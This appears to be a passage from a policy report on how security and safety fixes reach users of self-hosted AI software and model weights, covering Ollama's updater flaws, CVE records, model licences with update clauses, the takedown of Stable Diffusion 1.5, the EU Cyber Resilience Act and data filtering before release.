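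Striga wrote to Ollama's security address and never got a reply, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. One maintainer acknowledged the report but then stopped replying, and CERT Polska took over after about five weeks. Hartmann records that the maintainers added a fix to their code on 11 May. The fix reached users in version 0.23.3, dated 13 May in pkg.go.dev's *ollama* (2026), a listing for a modified copy of the program.

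The repair took 106 days, and for the last 14 of them the flaws were public but users had no fix to install. None of these accounts reports an attack on real users. The fix is included in version 0.23.3 and later for Windows, and Ollama had released much later versions by November.

During those two weeks, Striga's co-founder advised users to turn off automatic downloads. This was sensible, but users then had to remember to turn them back on. Anyone who didn't may still have the faulty updater, along with every other flaw that Ollama's maintainers have fixed since.

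Automatic updates can also stop working without any attacker. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a page that reproduces Ollama's release notes, has two examples from early 2026:

- Version 0.17.1, which contained the Bleeding Llama fix, did not update itself to 0.17.4. Its users had to download the program again.
- Until version 0.18.0, the app's "Reset to Defaults" button could turn off automatic downloads of updates.

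The Windows flaws show that updaters must be built carefully, but they are a weak reason to do without them. Ollama's macOS version already checked its downloads properly, so the maintainers knew how to do it. For a laptop owner who would otherwise never update, a well-built updater is probably the most effective way to keep serving software current. An updater is less suitable for weights, because an update that changes right answers to wrong ones can do harm before anyone has tested it.

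### Labels, identifiers and inventories

Maintainers need only one line of text to label a security fix, and the late notice of the Bleeding Llama fix is a good reason to include the label. Ollama's maintainers left it out again in May, when the release notes for 0.23.3 listed the updater repair as "harden update flows" alongside changes to test code and image generation.

A CVE helps scanners only if its record is accurate. OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), last modified on 12 August, lists affected versions only up to 0.17.5 and lists no fixed version. CERT Polska had confirmed the flaw only up to 0.17.5 and warned that other versions might have it too. Striga then found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0, and Hartmann counts everything up to 0.23.2 as vulnerable.

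A scanner that compares version numbers with OSV's range would therefore pass a Windows laptop running 0.20.0, which was vulnerable. The warning about untested versions is in the description, which most scanners can't use. NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, the US government's record of the second flaw, doesn't list a fixed version either. Correcting the two records would take little work and might help more people than more press coverage would.

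A public security warning doesn't guarantee a quick update. When Ollama 0.24.0 came out in May 2026, the US Defense Department's software catalogue was still moving from version 0.12.11, which lacked the Bleeding Llama fix. The vulnerability had had a public CVE identifier for at least a week by then, so the lack of one no longer explained the delay. Other protections may have covered the catalogue's users.

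Model weights have no widely followed equivalent of the CVE feeds that list software vulnerabilities. A fix to a model may appear only in the release notes of a different product. In early 2026, some Qwen3.5 models repeated themselves when people ran them in Ollama. Ollama announced a fix in the release notes for version 0.17.5 and added in brackets that users might have to download the model again. People whose copy of Ollama updated automatically had no reason to read those notes.

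Ollama's app can tell users that a model is out of date, but before version 0.19.0 it sometimes did so by mistake. The app now also receives a list of recommended models from Ollama's servers, and the maintainers could use the same connection to warn users about faulty models. They would need to reserve these warnings for real faults, because people learn to ignore false alarms and warnings that arrive with every new release.

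An inventory helps an organisation work out which of its machines a notice affects. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for machine-readable lists of software components, can both include AI models. The entry for each model should record the commit code or digest, because many model names lack a version number. If a developer then announced that a set of files was faulty, an operator could search the inventory for it in seconds.

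Making the list also turns up forgotten servers, which no notice could have reached. The list mostly takes staff time, because it is useful only while someone keeps it current. People who run a model at home are unlikely to make one.

### Licences that ask users to update

Some developers have made updating a condition of using their model. The best-known example is the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). Clause 7 requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." The licensor also reserves the right to update the model electronically and to restrict misuse remotely, but has no technical means of doing either on most self-hosted machines.

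The clause came from BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences of this type, says it was meant for critical failures. But users pointed out that it could require them to pay to move to every new version, even a worse one. A later licence in the same family, OpenRAIL++-M, omits the clause.

By 24 March 2025, Google had also removed from its *Gemma Terms of Use* a requirement that users "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison (2024) had noticed the requirement in the first terms and objected that one of the main benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The current terms, which do not cover Gemma 4, say only that Google may update Gemma from time to time.

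Dropping the clause was probably right. Read strictly, it would have pushed operators from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, which was easier to misuse in Mitra's tests. A clause covering only named faults that the developer has documented would avoid this problem.

Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, propose something close to that, though with much stronger powers. A developer could release a model under a "Modifiable" version of a familiar licence. It could later require users to move to a newer version, add restrictions on use or withdraw the licence altogether. Gagnon and colleagues attach four conditions:

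- The change must apply to all users in the same position, so the developer can't single out a competitor.
- The developer must act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability. It can't use the power to start charging.
- Anyone who has passed the model on must pass on the notice too.
- Users must get time to comply, in proportion to the problem. In the paper's own example they get 30 days.

For the painkiller fault, the developer would revoke the licence for the old weights, offer the corrected ones under the same terms and set a deadline. A company with a legal department would then have a strong reason to stop postponing the decision. Many companies already use tools that check their software licences, and these could report the change.

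Enforcement is the first difficulty. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to talk to a user who breaks the terms, then to ask the hosting platform to remove the offending model, and to go to court only in exceptional cases. Somebody has to notice the breach first, and while a derivative with the wrong licence is visible on Hugging Face, an old model running on a private server isn't.

Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, criticises the Stable Diffusion licence for requiring people who pass the model on to make its restrictions "enforceable" without specifying by whom. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) argues that developers can't yet track what happens to their terms in practice. Gagnon and colleagues accept that notices in the licence files alone would probably not reach every downstream licence.

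The objection about openness is at least as serious. Businesses build on open-source software partly because nobody can later take away their right to use it. Under the proposal, a company could lose the right to use a model it had spent months adapting, and a researcher could lose the right to run the version that a published result depends on. The developer would also be the first to judge whether its own actions were in good faith.

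Gagnon and colleagues call it defeatist to accept that a released model can never be recalled. But their proposal could apply only to future models whose developers chose such a licence, and some developers are moving towards simpler terms. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that DeepSeek used a custom licence with restrictions for its early models but now uses MIT, a short and permissive standard licence.

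Gagnon and colleagues advise users not to pull files automatically from other people's repositories without regularly checking the licence. This is good advice if the terms can change, but it would delay corrections for some users who now get them automatically.

### What happened when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed

A developer can stop offering a model even if it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. In August 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from the Hugging Face page of its publisher, Runway. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had used this model in particular to make images of child sexual abuse, and raised the possibility that it was removed for that reason.

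The removal alerted some people. Visitors to Runway's page for the model got an error, as did programs that tried to download it from there. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others on Hugging Face that the model was gone and that they should use something else. Programs that had already saved the necessary files could keep running as before.

Many users who got the error could resume work without a newer model. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked how to get access, another user recommended a repository that had the same content, including the 2022 weights, under a different name. Switching to it required changing one line.

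Several people uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, warns visitors that the page mirrors a deprecated original. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, describes its copy as an archive and says the model is several major generations behind. Both pages are more open about the model's age than many publishers are, but visitors can still download the files after reading the warnings.

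The removal also meant that programs using Runway's page could no longer receive corrected files published there under the old name. A program that switched to a copy depends on whoever uploaded it, who may never update it. A publisher that wants to move users to a better version may do more good by leaving the page up, replacing the files and putting a warning at the top.

Removal makes more sense when the aim is to limit new copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that removal can slow a model's spread. How quickly it happens matters a great deal. Microsoft deleted its WizardLM 2 model soon after publishing it in April 2024, because the company had skipped a test for toxic output, but Gagnon and colleagues report that people had already downloaded and reshared it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for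 almost two years before it was removed.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Maintainers of serving software have so far decided for themselves how to label and deliver fixes. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which applies in stages, limits that choice for manufacturers who sell hardware or software in the EU.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It must also tell affected users and explain what they can do. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to:

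- fix flaws without delay throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years
- provide security updates free of charge in most cases, with a message explaining what users should do
- publish information about a flaw once a fix is available
- keep security fixes separate from new features where this is technically feasible
- install security updates automatically by default where appropriate, and let users opt out
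- distribute updates securely
- keep a machine-readable list of the main components in the product.

Several of these duties address failures in the Ollama cases. A manufacturer that released a fix like the one in 0.17.1 would have to disclose the flaw itself instead of leaving disclosure to the researchers. It would also need a good reason for bundling the fix with new features. An updater that didn't check its downloads would be hard to reconcile with the duty to distribute updates securely.

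The Act covers free and open-source software only when somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a program and earns nothing from it has no duties. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and don't face fines. Ollama is free, but its maker also sells a cloud subscription through it, so the Act probably applies. A company that builds an open-source program into its own product is responsible for the security of the whole product, including the open-source code.

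The Act fits model files less well because it defines software as computer code and does not mention model weights. Weights inside a commercial app would presumably count as part of that product. It is much less clear whether a file of weights on its own would count, and a site such as Hugging Face does not become a seller just by hosting one.

The Act also focuses on weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Recommending a dangerous dose of painkillers to an honest user is a different kind of fault, so the Act might not require even a commercial developer to release an update.

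Most of the Act doesn't apply for another year, so nobody can yet say how much it will shorten the lag. It should get fixes published and users notified sooner, and automatic updates could shorten the remaining delay for people who leave them switched on. But the Act places duties on manufacturers and doesn't require server owners to install updates.

### Safeguards before release

Users of ordinary open-source software don't have to wait for the original developer to fix a flaw, because anyone with the skill can repair the code. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains why this works poorly for models. Outsiders can retrain published weights to adjust a model's behaviour, but without the training data they can't rebuild the model to remove a deep flaw. They may have to ask the developer for a new version and then reapply their own changes to it.

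If developers prevent a fault before release, they don't need to update the model to fix it, so prevention is worth more when later correction is unreliable. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute tested this with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added after training, and it did not noticeably reduce the model's general performance.

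Filtering isn't dependable yet. Casper and colleagues report that it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in several studies, but that one version was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. Filtering may also be of little use against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

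In one study, filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though the filter also removed many harmless documents. Fixing a mistake can take more computing power, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Filtering the training data would not have prevented the painkiller error, since a model trained on less medical text could easily give worse advice. Ordinary testing by pharmacists might have caught it. For deliberate misuse, the AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors the model's weights so that they can try to retrain it as an attacker would. Its researchers rate both these audits and data filtering among the most important measures available, although they call their ratings best guesses.

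If an audit goes badly, the developer can fix the model, offer it only as a hosted service or not release it. Each choice burdens people who would have used the weights well, and burdens them more than a month of extra testing would. These people include researchers who need a fixed copy and organisations that can't send their data to a provider.
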